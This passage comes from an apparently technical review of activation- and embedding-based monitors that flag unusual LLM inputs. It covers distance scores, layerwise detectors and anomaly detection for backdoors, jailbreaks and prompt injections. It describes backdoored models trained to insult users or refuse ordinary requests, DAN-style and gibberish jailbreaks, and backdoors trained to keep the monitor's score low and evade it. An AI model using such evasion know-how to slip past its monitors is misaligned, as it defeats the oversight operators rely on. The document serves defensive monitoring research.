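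The step from entropy to surprisal worked on plain documents and models without chat training. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a context and measured how the entropy changed. With chat formatting, entropy fell even when the token's surprisal equaled the entropy of the model's prediction. A live conversation mixes the user's words, the model's earlier answers and often retrieved documents, so a single threshold for all of them would compare quantities that behave differently. The link to dimension may hold in chat models, but the evidence from plain documents does not establish it.

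The same study suggests a more direct way to read surprise from activations. G. and Lindsey grouped layer 21 activations by how surprising the incoming token was, and the group averages lay in order along a curve. Pushing activations towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the output, so the model uses this information. A probe could read each token's position along the curve without computing distances between tokens. The probe would probably need retraining for chat, since the curves for web text in the original model and for chat answers in the chat model pointed in almost unrelated directions.

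None of this concerns wrong answers, which are often what an operator most wants to catch. Joshi and colleagues compared last-layer dimension with accuracy on multiple-choice questions across 28 models and called dimension a "very weak" proxy for accuracy. Among six Llama models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower dimension, but the correlation ranged from −0.72 on a sentiment test to −0.02 on humanities questions. Among all the models that beat guessing, the correlation was −0.81 on another sentiment test and close to zero on most tests of knowledge. These correlations are between models, each measured over a whole dataset, so they give no reason to expect a wrong answer to a single prompt with high dimension.

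## Distance from normal prompts: when unusual inputs score as normal

Distance from a reference set is the other signal that needs no labelled examples of problem inputs. Two papers from 2026 give conflicting results on how well it works. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, a detector they trained only on safe text, beats most specialised safety classifiers. Saghir found that a distance score can rank hateful messages as more normal than ordinary ones, even when the features used to compute the score distinguish the two groups.

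### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 passes each prompt through three embedding models, networks that turn each text into a single point and place texts with similar meanings close together. T3 then computes features from each point's nearest neighbours. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) first developed this approach for images in *Forte*.

Imagine a ball around each reference point that just reaches the point's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The new prompt has a ball too, but this one reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. The four features are:

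- Precision is 1 if the new point lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new point, divided by $k$ times the number of reference points.
- Recall is the share of reference points inside the new point's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new point's ball contains at least one reference point, and 0 otherwise.

With three embedding models, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 splits the safe prompts in half, computes the 12 numbers for one half against the other, and fits a density model to the results. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe prompts as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of them. A new prompt gets a high score if its 12 numbers would be unusual for a safe prompt.

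T3 doesn't use the monitored model's hidden states, so an operator can apply it to a model accessed through an API. For the same reason, its results are only indirect evidence about those states.

### T3's error rates

Ganguly and colleagues report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" for T3. The published figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when its threshold lets through 95% of the safe ones. They fit this better than the stated definition, which is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when the threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but matches no whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but matches no whole number out of 1,500.

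On this reading, the false-alarm rate would be 5% in every test, which is too high for a live monitor when attacks are rare. The paper's large reductions in "false positives" would be reductions in missed cases. The table uses this reading and covers the support vector version of T3 and the plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, which Ganguly and colleagues tested as a baseline.

| Source of harmful text | T3 AUROC | Missed by T3 at 5% false alarms | Mahalanobis AUROC |
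|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% | 0.73 |
| Davidson | 0.99 | 4% | 0.63 |
| Civil Comments | 0.97 | 17% | 0.62 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 0.23 |

The top three rows are toxic posts and comments, and the other six are harmful requests and attacks. T3 does very well on the toxic text and much worse on most of the requests, many of which are short and plainly worded. PolyGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harms, scores between 0.79 and 0.87 on all six collections of requests and beats this version of T3 on four of them. On four of the six, the Mahalanobis distance ranks prompts strongly backwards, so it tends to score harmful requests as more normal than the normal prompts. Saghir's effect therefore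 also appears in the baselines of the paper that argues for using distance.

T3's AUROC is between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, although Ganguly and colleagues describe its training text as English. They compare the harmful prompts in each language with one general collection of safe prompts, so a detector that flagged nearly everything in Japanese could also do well on the Japanese test. For a public service, it would be more useful to compare harmful and harmless prompts in the same language.

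The speed test ran T3 inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and checked the output every 20 tokens. Generation for 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without it, an overhead of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, it took 40.29 seconds with T3 and 38.01 without it, an overhead of 6%. The served model had 125 million parameters, while one of T3's three embedding models has about 600 million. A larger served model would take longer per token, which should reduce T3's share of the time, but it would also leave less idle time on the chip for T3 to use. The test used 1,000 reference prompts, far fewer than the 40,000 in the main experiments.

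### When only one prompt in the batch is unusual

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, which is a problem if attacks are rare. Take $k = 1$ and reference points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A batch contains prompts at 1.4, 2.5 and 10. The prompt at 10 is clearly foreign, but the nearest other prompt in the batch is 7.5 away, so its ball extends down to 2.5 and contains the reference point at 3. Its recall is 0.25, and its coverage is 1, as it would be for a typical normal prompt. If the batch also contains a foreign prompt at 10.5, the ball's radius shrinks to 0.5 and both features fall to 0.

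The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If a batch contains one foreign prompt, the reference set and the rest of the batch are two samples of the same normal traffic. Wherever the foreign prompt lies, each reference point is as likely to be among its nearest neighbours as each other prompt in the batch. In a batch of $n$ prompts, its expected recall is therefore $k/n$, the value Ganguly and colleagues derive for a normal prompt. The same argument applies to coverage. On average, recall and coverage can't reveal a lone foreign prompt, but they detect groups of similar foreign prompts.

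T3 relies heavily on features that depend on the batch. In four comparisons, the full detector missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful texts. With only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, it missed 21 to 35%. Those two features still separated harmful from normal texts well, with an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.97, but the higher miss rates better indicate how T3 would perform on traffic in which attacks are rare and unrelated.

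### Source and length in the T3 tests

Ganguly and colleagues do not match the lengths of safe and harmful texts, and in most tests the two come from different datasets. T3 got an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as study questions, but the normal prompts were general instructions from another dataset. The test included no harmless study questions, so T3 could have succeeded by recognising the study-question style.

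A better test used OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. T3 learned from 3,500 of the harmless prompts and got an AUROC of 0.93 on the rest, missing about a quarter of the toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 missed 15%. This is reasonable evidence that distance can detect more than a change of dataset, though prompt length could still contribute to the result.

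In another test, the methods had to distinguish chatbot responses that people had preferred from ones they had rejected, all from the same collection. T3 and every other method scored close to 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the preferred responses, some of which contain lists of profanities, and conclude that the method depends on a clean reference set. In their appendix, they list the same collection as a source of T3's main reference set, although they say in the main text that this set contains nothing toxic.

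### Saghir's test with matched lengths

Saghir measures distance in the model's own activations, mainly those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and reduces each prompt to nine numbers. Four describe how much the activations change direction from layer to layer, and a fifth measures this at one early layer. Two describe how the spread across tokens changes through the network. The last two compare the outputs of attention with those of the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Saghir chose these features from 21 candidates using labelled development data and then kept them fixed.

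The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of 200 to 250 normal prompts. The main tests cover toxic chat messages, jailbreaks, hateful tweets and spam texts, each compared with normal examples from the same dataset.

Text length can affect many activation statistics. If a detector averages over tokens, random differences between tokens cancel out more in a long prompt than in a short one. Long prompts then tend to lie closer to the centre, even if only their length is unusual. In the Spam dataset, the spam messages were more than twice as long as the normal ones, so a score could appear to detect spam when it was only measuring length.

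To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by number of tokens and took equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each bin. The table shows the AUROC before and after matching for Saghir's score and for Input-D²H, a hallucination detector that Saghir adapted for use on prompts.

| Task | Input-D²H, before | Input-D²H, after | Saghir's score, before | Saghir's score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
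| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreak | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| ToxicChat | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| HateSpeech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Input-D²H goes from excellent to almost useless on Spam when the two classes are matched by length. Saghir's score keeps its performance there, so matching doesn't make every detector look worse. However, just 30% of the Spam texts remain after matching, and the result applies only to lengths that both classes share. If spam is longer in live traffic, length is a legitimate clue, but an operator can get it by counting tokens.

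### Good features and a backward ranking

Saghir's score ranks toxic chat messages and hateful tweets backwards both before and after matching. To test whether the features were uninformative, Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine numbers with labelled examples. On new, length-matched hateful tweets, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.644 and the distance score had 0.444. For toxic chat messages, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457, though 0.457 is uncertain enough to be compatible with chance.

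The classifier is too weak to be a good alarm, but it shows that the features contain information that distance does not capture. The reversal is also fairly small.

Because the features were selected using labelled development data, Saghir repeated the selection four times, leaving out one task each time. The two reversals remained, and they also largely held across five models from four families. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the main model, and in the remaining one it was exactly 0.5.

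Saghir then fixed the features and the direction of the score before testing two new datasets. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the score had an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic comments, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier run on a smaller sample had been inconclusive. For ironic tweets against ordinary tweets, the score had an AUROC of 0.435, while a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.614. Irony is harmless, so the effect isn't specific to toxic language.

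Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on Civil Comments, where it scored 0.97. The detectors use different models and features, and the comparisons differ too. Their test compared toxic comments with instructions to chatbots, while Saghir's compared them with non-toxic comments of similar length. T3's result is relevant to a chatbot that rarely receives text resembling online comments, but Saghir's comparison is more realistic for a site where every input is a comment.

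Many of Saghir's tests showed no reversal. The score worked on new spam messages, with an AUROC of 0.742. It was clearly better than chance in five of ten further evaluations, and the other five were inconclusive. The successes included encyclopedia categories (0.79), prompt injections (0.71) and news topics (0.69). Distance seems to work better when the subject or type of text changes than when the tone changes.

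### Why an unusual group can score as normal

In all four main tasks, the centre of the unusual group was farther from the reference mean than the centre of the normal group. Individual unusual prompts can still score no higher than normal ones, because a prompt's distance also depends on how widely its group scatters around its own centre.

In one dimension, let $\mu$ be the reference mean and $\nu$ the mean of some group. For each member $x$ of the group, $x-\mu = (x-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)$. Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(x-\nu)(\nu-\mu)$. The average of $x-\nu$ over the group is zero, so the cross term vanishes and

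$$\text{mean of } (x-\mu)^2 = (\nu-\mu)^2 + \text{variance of the group}$$

The mean squared distance is the squared displacement of the centre plus the spread of the group. For several features, with group covariance $C$ and reference covariance $\Sigma$, it becomes

$$(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Saghir adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it, which keeps the calculation stable.

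Suppose normal prompts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and unusual prompts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A group's mean squared distance from the normal mean is the square of its own mean plus its variance, which is 1 for the normal prompts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the unusual ones. The unusual prompts are therefore closer to the normal mean on average, even though their own mean differs from it.

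If both groups follow bell curves, distance has an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking the same prompts by their position on the line, from left to right, gives about 0.67. A classifier trained on labelled examples can therefore work on features where distance fails, because it can learn that unusual prompts tend to lie on the right, while distance treats both sides alike.

The result is even worse at the largest distances, which are the only ones that trigger an alarm. In this example, a threshold of 2 flags about 4.6% of the normal prompts and 0.13% of the unusual ones, so the monitor would mostly flag the strangest normal prompts.

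In Saghir's new hateful tweets, the displaced centre added 0.38 to the mean squared distance relative to ordinary tweets, but the smaller spread subtracted 2.08. For spam, the displaced centre added 5.09 and the larger spread added 4.34, so both made the spam easier to detect.

Spread may matter even more when a detector uses full activations. The mean squared Mahalanobis distance of normal points is roughly equal to the number of features, which is 4,096 for the models in the intrinsic-dimension study. If a group's centre is five standard deviations away, that adds 25 to its mean squared distance, but a variance 1% smaller than normal subtracts 41. This is an extrapolation, since Saghir tested only summary features in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

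### Attempts to repair the score

If small spread causes the reversal, equalising the two groups' spread might fix it. Saghir tried this by moving all the unusual points directly towards or away from their group's centre until the spreads matched. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chat. It fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, whose large spread had helped detection.

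On Civil Comments, equalising the spread put the mean squared distances in the right order, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488. A few very distant prompts can raise a group's mean without changing most of the pairwise comparisons behind the AUROC. An operator also can't do this on live traffic without already knowing which prompts are unusual.

Reversing the score improves detection of hateful tweets but ruins detection of spam. Using a labelled validation sample to choose the direction raised the average AUROC on new data from 0.575 to 0.625, but an operator with labels could train a classifier instead.

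Another approach needs no labels. It flags prompts whose distance is either unusually small or unusually large. This raised the AUROC on hateful tweets from 0.406 to 0.494, which is still no better than chance, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. These figures differ from the earlier ones because the method needs half of the reference set to determine which distances are normal.

Changing the score altogether moves the failures to other tasks. Saghir compared the nine-feature distance with the model's surprisal and with a nearest-neighbour distance based on averaged last-layer activations. The length-matched AUROCs on development data were:

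| Task | Surprisal | Last-layer neighbours | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Jailbreak | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| HateSpeech | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Spam | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| News topics | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Surprisal ranks spam as less unusual than normal messages because the spam was generally easier for the model to predict. No score in the table is reliable on all five tasks, so operators would have to test their chosen score on examples of the kinds of input they want to flag.

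### Learning which tokens to compare

Better pooling of the tokens can make distance scores more sensitive. Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to avoid the loss of information that comes from averaging all tokens equally. It learns $M$ directions from normal text. For each direction $w_j$, it gives more weight to tokens that align with $w_j$ and computes a weighted average $\bar z_j$. The squared distance is

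$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^{\top}\bar z_j - w_j^{\top}\mu_j\right)^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the corresponding weighted average over all tokens in the reference set. With equal weights and as many directions as coordinates, this reduces to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

The paper's two-token example, in which normal and foreign sequences have the same average, shows how weighting tokens can help. The version of AP-OOD used for this example gives more weight to tokens closer to $w$. If $w$ is (1, 1), nearly all the weight in a normal sequence goes to the token at (1, 1), so $w^{\top}\bar z$ is about 2. In a foreign sequence, the tokens are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so $w^{\top}\bar z$ is about 0 however they are weighted, which makes the two kinds of sequence easy to separate.

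Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summariser trained on BBC articles, using the model's own token vectors. They set the threshold to pass 95% of normal inputs. AP-OOD missed an average of 4.7% of texts from four other datasets, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Mahalanobis distance missed 92% and AP-OOD missed 13%. On a translation model, however, AP-OOD missed 70% of unusual inputs, only slightly better than the 77% missed using the model's loss on its own output.

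The foreign inputs again come from different datasets, so AP-OOD may partly detect publishers' formatting or typical lengths. A standard opening line could be enough to identify an outlet. The centre-and-spread identity also applies to AP-OOD's squared distance, so a tightly clustered foreign group could still score as normal. Hofmann and colleagues check a language model with 160 million parameters but leave large language models to future work.

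Distance can also improve a detector trained on labelled data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines guard models, which are trained to recognise misaligned behaviour, with Mahalanobis distance and perplexity. Adding both scores to the guard models raised the average detection rate by 7 percentage points and improved it on all but one dataset. Mahalanobis distance worked better on the trained guard model's activations than on a pretrained model's, so its better results also depended on labelled training.

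## Changes between layers: one detector for backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Four of Saghir's nine features describe how activations change direction from layer to layer. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) base a detector entirely on changes between layers. The detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), learns from about 200 ordinary prompts and needs no examples of attacks.

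They test the detector on jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model processes, such as an email, to divert the model from the task its user or operator set.

Min and colleagues expect the activations for an ordinary prompt to change smoothly from layer to layer. An input that diverts the model should cause an abnormal jump between some layers, whatever the type of attack.

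### From layer changes to a single score

LCF reads only the last token of the prompt. Attention lets that token's activation draw on everything before it, so it can serve as a summary of the prompt. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector of jailbreaks and injections trained on labeled examples. In three of four comparisons, using the last token worked better than averaging over tokens.

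If $h_\ell$ is the last token's activation at layer $\ell$, the change to the next layer is $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$. The operator runs the 200 ordinary prompts through the model and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every coordinate of every change. The distance of a new prompt at layer $\ell$ is then

$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

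where $j$ runs over the coordinates. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 examples there is little choice, because nobody can invert a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates.

Min and colleagues want the scaling because they found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in coordinates that hardly vary on ordinary prompts.

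Distances have different typical sizes at different layers, so LCF standardises them. If ordinary prompts have an average distance of 64 at some layer, with a standard deviation of 2, a new prompt at a distance of 72 gets a standardised score of 4. One such score per layer gives a profile $z$ of 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model. LCF combines them in a second Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}$$

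where $\bar z$ is the average profile and $\hat\Sigma$ is an estimate of how the layers' scores vary together. Moderate deviations at several layers can add up to a high score, especially if those layers do not normally deviate in that combination.

### Why 200 examples need shrinkage

A model with 48 layers has 48 variances and 1,128 covariances to estimate, and 200 prompts are too few to do this well. By chance, some combinations of layers will vary too little in the sample, so distances computed with the inverse covariance matrix will be too large in those directions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, a standard formula for random matrices gives a smallest estimated variance of about 0.26 for 48 layers and 200 prompts. This would inflate squared distances in that direction almost fourfold.

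Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, reduce this error by mixing the sample covariance matrix $S$ with a much simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma = \rho\, m I + (1-\rho)\,S$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $m$ is the average variance, so $mI$ describes layers that all vary equally and independently. The weight $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. It is calculated from the data and increases with the estimated noise in $S$. If $m$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.2, an estimated variance of 0.26 becomes 0.41. This pull towards the average, called shrinkage, introduces some bias but makes the inverse much more stable.

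The calculation takes very little compute. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates, it needs roughly 700,000 additions and multiplications, compared with about 16 trillion for the model's own pass over 1,024 tokens. Unlike estimating intrinsic dimension, it takes no more compute for longer prompts. Min and colleagues found that throughput on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed within 0.1% of the unmonitored speed.

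### The leave-one-out threshold and its overshoot

The simplest threshold is the score that 10% of the 200 ordinary prompts exceed. But those prompts also determined the averages and covariances, so they lie closer to the centre than new prompts do. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in regression, where a model's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data.

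LCF uses leave-one-out calibration to try to correct for this. It sets one prompt aside, re-estimates the covariance matrix from the other 199 and scores the held-out prompt. It repeats this for all 200 prompts and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

The actual rate exceeded the 10% target in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests and in every jailbreak and injection test, where it reached a maximum of 22%. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from the small calibration set. With 200 calibration prompts and about 200 test prompts, chance errors of around 3 percentage points would be normal, but they should fall on both sides of the target. Tests that use the same ordinary prompts would share some of these errors, but this is unlikely to explain an overshoot across four models and several kinds of text.

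A more likely cause is that when the procedure scores a calibration prompt, it leaves that prompt out of only the covariance step, as the paper describes it. The means and standard deviations of the coordinates still come from all 200 prompts. If the coordinates follow bell curves, a new prompt's distance at each layer will be about 1% larger than a calibration prompt's. A typical distance in 4,096 coordinates is 64, so the bias is about 0.64. If the coordinates were independent, distances would vary between ordinary prompts by only about 0.7. Real coordinates are correlated, so the bias matters less, but it still pushes new prompts towards the threshold. It may not be the full explanation. The injection tests used only 80 calibration prompts, which should increase the bias, but they overshot by about the same amount.

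Even a complete leave-one-out procedure has no general guarantee. Barber and colleagues construct cases in which it fails entirely, and propose a modified version whose error rate is at most twice the target. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a simpler remedy that fits the detector on some ordinary examples and sets the threshold on others, called the calibration set. This keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below the target if new traffic resembles the calibration set, but leaves fewer examples for each step.

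### Backdoors

Min and colleagues trained backdoors into four open-weight models. They used seven kinds of trigger, ranging from a single odd word to a whole style of writing, and two hidden behaviours (insulting the user and refusing an ordinary request). They tested each of the 56 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour on about 200 ordinary and 200 triggered prompts.

| Model | Layers | Missed, reported average | Missed, all 14 combinations | False alarms |
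|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The two averages differ because Min and colleagues exclude one compromised version of Llama and one of Qwen2.5-14B, on which LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. These models also misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so the triggered and ordinary prompts nearly overlapped. Even the best single layer separated them with an AUROC of about 0.67.

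The exclusion is reasonable for evaluating whether LCF finds dormant backdoors, since ordinary testing would probably reveal a model that insults people without a trigger. But it also shows a limit of calibrating on the model under suspicion. LCF has no clean model for comparison, so if the model already misbehaves on the calibration prompts, LCF treats that misbehaviour as normal.

CleanGen, an earlier defence, compares the model's output with that of a trusted second model and takes twice the GPU memory. It let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama, fewer than LCF, but 12.3% on Gemma. On Llama, 2.2% of CleanGen's answers to ordinary prompts were incoherent, while LCF blocked 12.5% of ordinary prompts.

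An attacker who knows about LCF can train a backdoor to keep LCF's score low. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama with three backdoors that LCF had caught every time. When the training pushed moderately for a low score, LCF still caught all three every time. Under the strongest push, it missed them 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of the time. A version of the detector that reads only the third-last layer missed each backdoor at least 90% of the time, so watching every layer makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

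### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

Min and colleagues ran the jailbreak tests on the four original models, without backdoors. The table's first row covers "DAN" prompts, in which the user tells the model to play an AI without rules. The second covers the gibberish strings produced by Zou and colleagues' automated attack.

| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
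|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish strings | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

Harmful requests without special framing are the hardest inputs for LCF to detect, as they were for the distance detectors in the previous section. On Llama, LCF flags them only about twice as often as ordinary prompts. The model seems to contain the information needed to detect them, because LLMScan, a detector trained with labels, separated them from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models. But LLMScan needs 65 to 113 passes through the model per prompt, which took 5 to 25 seconds.

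The 92% on Qwen2.5-14B may not reflect progress with scale, because that model also has the highest false-alarm rate. As in most of the T3 tests, the ordinary and harmful prompts come from different sources. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) tested another internal signal and found that harmful prompts were harder to separate when the tests included harmless requests written in the same style. Min and colleagues also do not check whether prompt length contributes to the jailbreak results, although role-play templates and added strings make a prompt longer.

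### Injected instructions and the length check

The injection tests are better controlled. They use 100 tasks about emails and 100 about computer code, each in three versions: one clean, one with a harmless instruction that changes the task, and one with malicious code. LCF calibrated on 80 clean tasks of the same type and scored the other 20, rotating until it had scored all 100.

The detector caught every injected text instruction in both settings on all four models, with false-alarm rates of 13 to 19%. In one example, Llama's score for a clean email task was 3.5, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding an instruction to answer in cipher raised the score to 19.

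LCF also caught all the malicious code injected into emails. When the code was injected into questions about code, LCF caught 43% of it on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one of the cases it missed on Llama, the injection lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, so the prompt looked more normal with the malicious code than without it.

An injection always adds text, so LCF could be reacting to length, as one of the detectors in Saghir's matched tests did. To check, Min and colleagues correlated the length each text injection added with the rise in score. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting, from −0.17 to −0.67, so longer injections tended to raise the score less. They also adjusted the average rise for length and report an effect 3 to 7 times as large as the unadjusted one. Their tables give 1.5 to 5.2 times, which still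 supports the conclusion that length doesn't explain the rise.

This is good evidence against a simple length effect, but it only compares injections with one another. Adding harmless text of the same length to each clean email would show whether LCF reacts to the instruction or to any interruption. In the printed examples, each injected instruction also has a conspicuous label, which a real attacker would have no reason to include.

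Min and colleagues describe a single threshold for all three threats, but in their tests they calibrated a separate threshold for each type of text. They found that thresholds calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to emails or code. The method handled all three threats, but an operator with mixed traffic would have to show that a single threshold works for all of it.

### Whether threats show at different depths

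Min and colleagues report that jailbreaks disturb the early layers most, injections the middle layers and backdoors the later ones. They offer this as preliminary evidence, and their detailed results follow the pattern less consistently. The best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the last third of the model in 34 of 56 combinations, in the middle third in 19 and in the first third in 3. On Llama, it was in the middle third more often than the last. For injected text instructions, the largest shifts were in late layers in four of the eight combinations.

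Other work partly supports the pattern for jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares each prompt with its nearest harmful and harmless neighbours at every layer. Jailbreaks tend to lie nearer the harmful examples in shallow layers and move towards the harmless ones in deeper layers. Nikolenko and colleagues instead found their strongest signal in the middle layers, but their test prompts came from collections of harmful requests. Min and colleagues also found that plain harmful requests, unlike the DAN prompts and gibberish strings, cause the largest deviations around the middle of the model.

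For backdoors, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that detection worked equally well at layers 14 to 26, and it recommends monitoring just one of them. This may be compatible with the LCF result. Each layer adds its output to what it receives, so information about a trigger can remain in the activations many layers after it first appears. LCF measures changes between layers, and information that merely persists causes no further change.

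LCF's detection rate depends heavily on which layers it reads. The version that reads only the third-to-last layer missed 0.1% of backdoor attacks on Gemma but 14.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, including 70% for one backdoor. Using all layers reduced the Qwen average to 0.9%, but it can also dilute a signal that is strong in only some layers. For two backdoors in Llama, the all-layer version missed 12% and 30% of attacks, while the single-layer version missed 1% or less.

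Operators could use confirmed cases to learn which layers to watch. *TMT* (2026), which detects backdoors in robot-control models, learns to predict each change between layers from normal runs and looks for large prediction errors. Once someone confirms an incident, it compares the incident's errors at every layer with those from normal runs. LCF has no such feedback from reviewers.

### A 15% flag rate as a review queue

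When LCF flags an input, the service returns a fixed fallback message instead of an answer. Having a person review flagged inputs would spare ordinary users some refusals, but few services could afford enough reviewers at these false-alarm rates.

In the earlier example, a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 need review. If LCF caught all 1,000 and flagged 15% of the rest, reviewers would receive 150,850 cases a day, and about one in 150 would be genuine. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours a day, or roughly 630 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers could check 2,400 cases a day. If they picked them at random, they would find about 16 of the 1,000.

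Reviewers would do better to start with the highest scores. The cipher instruction in the email example scored 19 to 38 on three models, where the thresholds were about 5, so attacks like this might rise to the top of the queue. This depends on how high the most unusual ordinary prompts score. Most plain harmful requests on Llama score below the threshold, so they would never enter the queue.

The false alarms also wouldn't reliably lead reviewers to wrong answers. Min and colleagues tested LCF on three of the models, using 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.58. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 48% on the lowest-scoring quarter of questions and 30% on the highest-scoring quarter, but Gemma was most accurate on the highest-scoring quarter.

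A higher threshold would shorten the queue, but 200 calibration prompts are too few for a very low false-alarm rate. In the method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, a prompt that scores above all 200 gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/201, or about 0.5%. At that rate, the service would still have about 5,000 false alarms a day. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration prompts, in addition to those used to fit the detector.

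Azov and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, using about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious training examples. On new text, their best detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, above the target but far below LCF's. Min and colleagues report their main detection rates only at a 10% false-alarm target, so it is unclear how many attacks LCF would catch with few enough false alarms for human reviewers to handle.

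## Ordinary-looking inputs, unusual behaviour: the "quirky" model tests

A model can give a bad answer to an ordinary question, which a detector of unusual text is unlikely to flag. Mechanistic anomaly detection is instead meant to flag answers that the model reached in an unusual way, so that someone can investigate them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the idea on "quirky" models, which it had trained to follow a faulty rule whenever certain names appeared in the prompt.

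### The normal reason for an answer

Paul Christiano proposed the technique in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, so the prediction alone will not reveal the theft.

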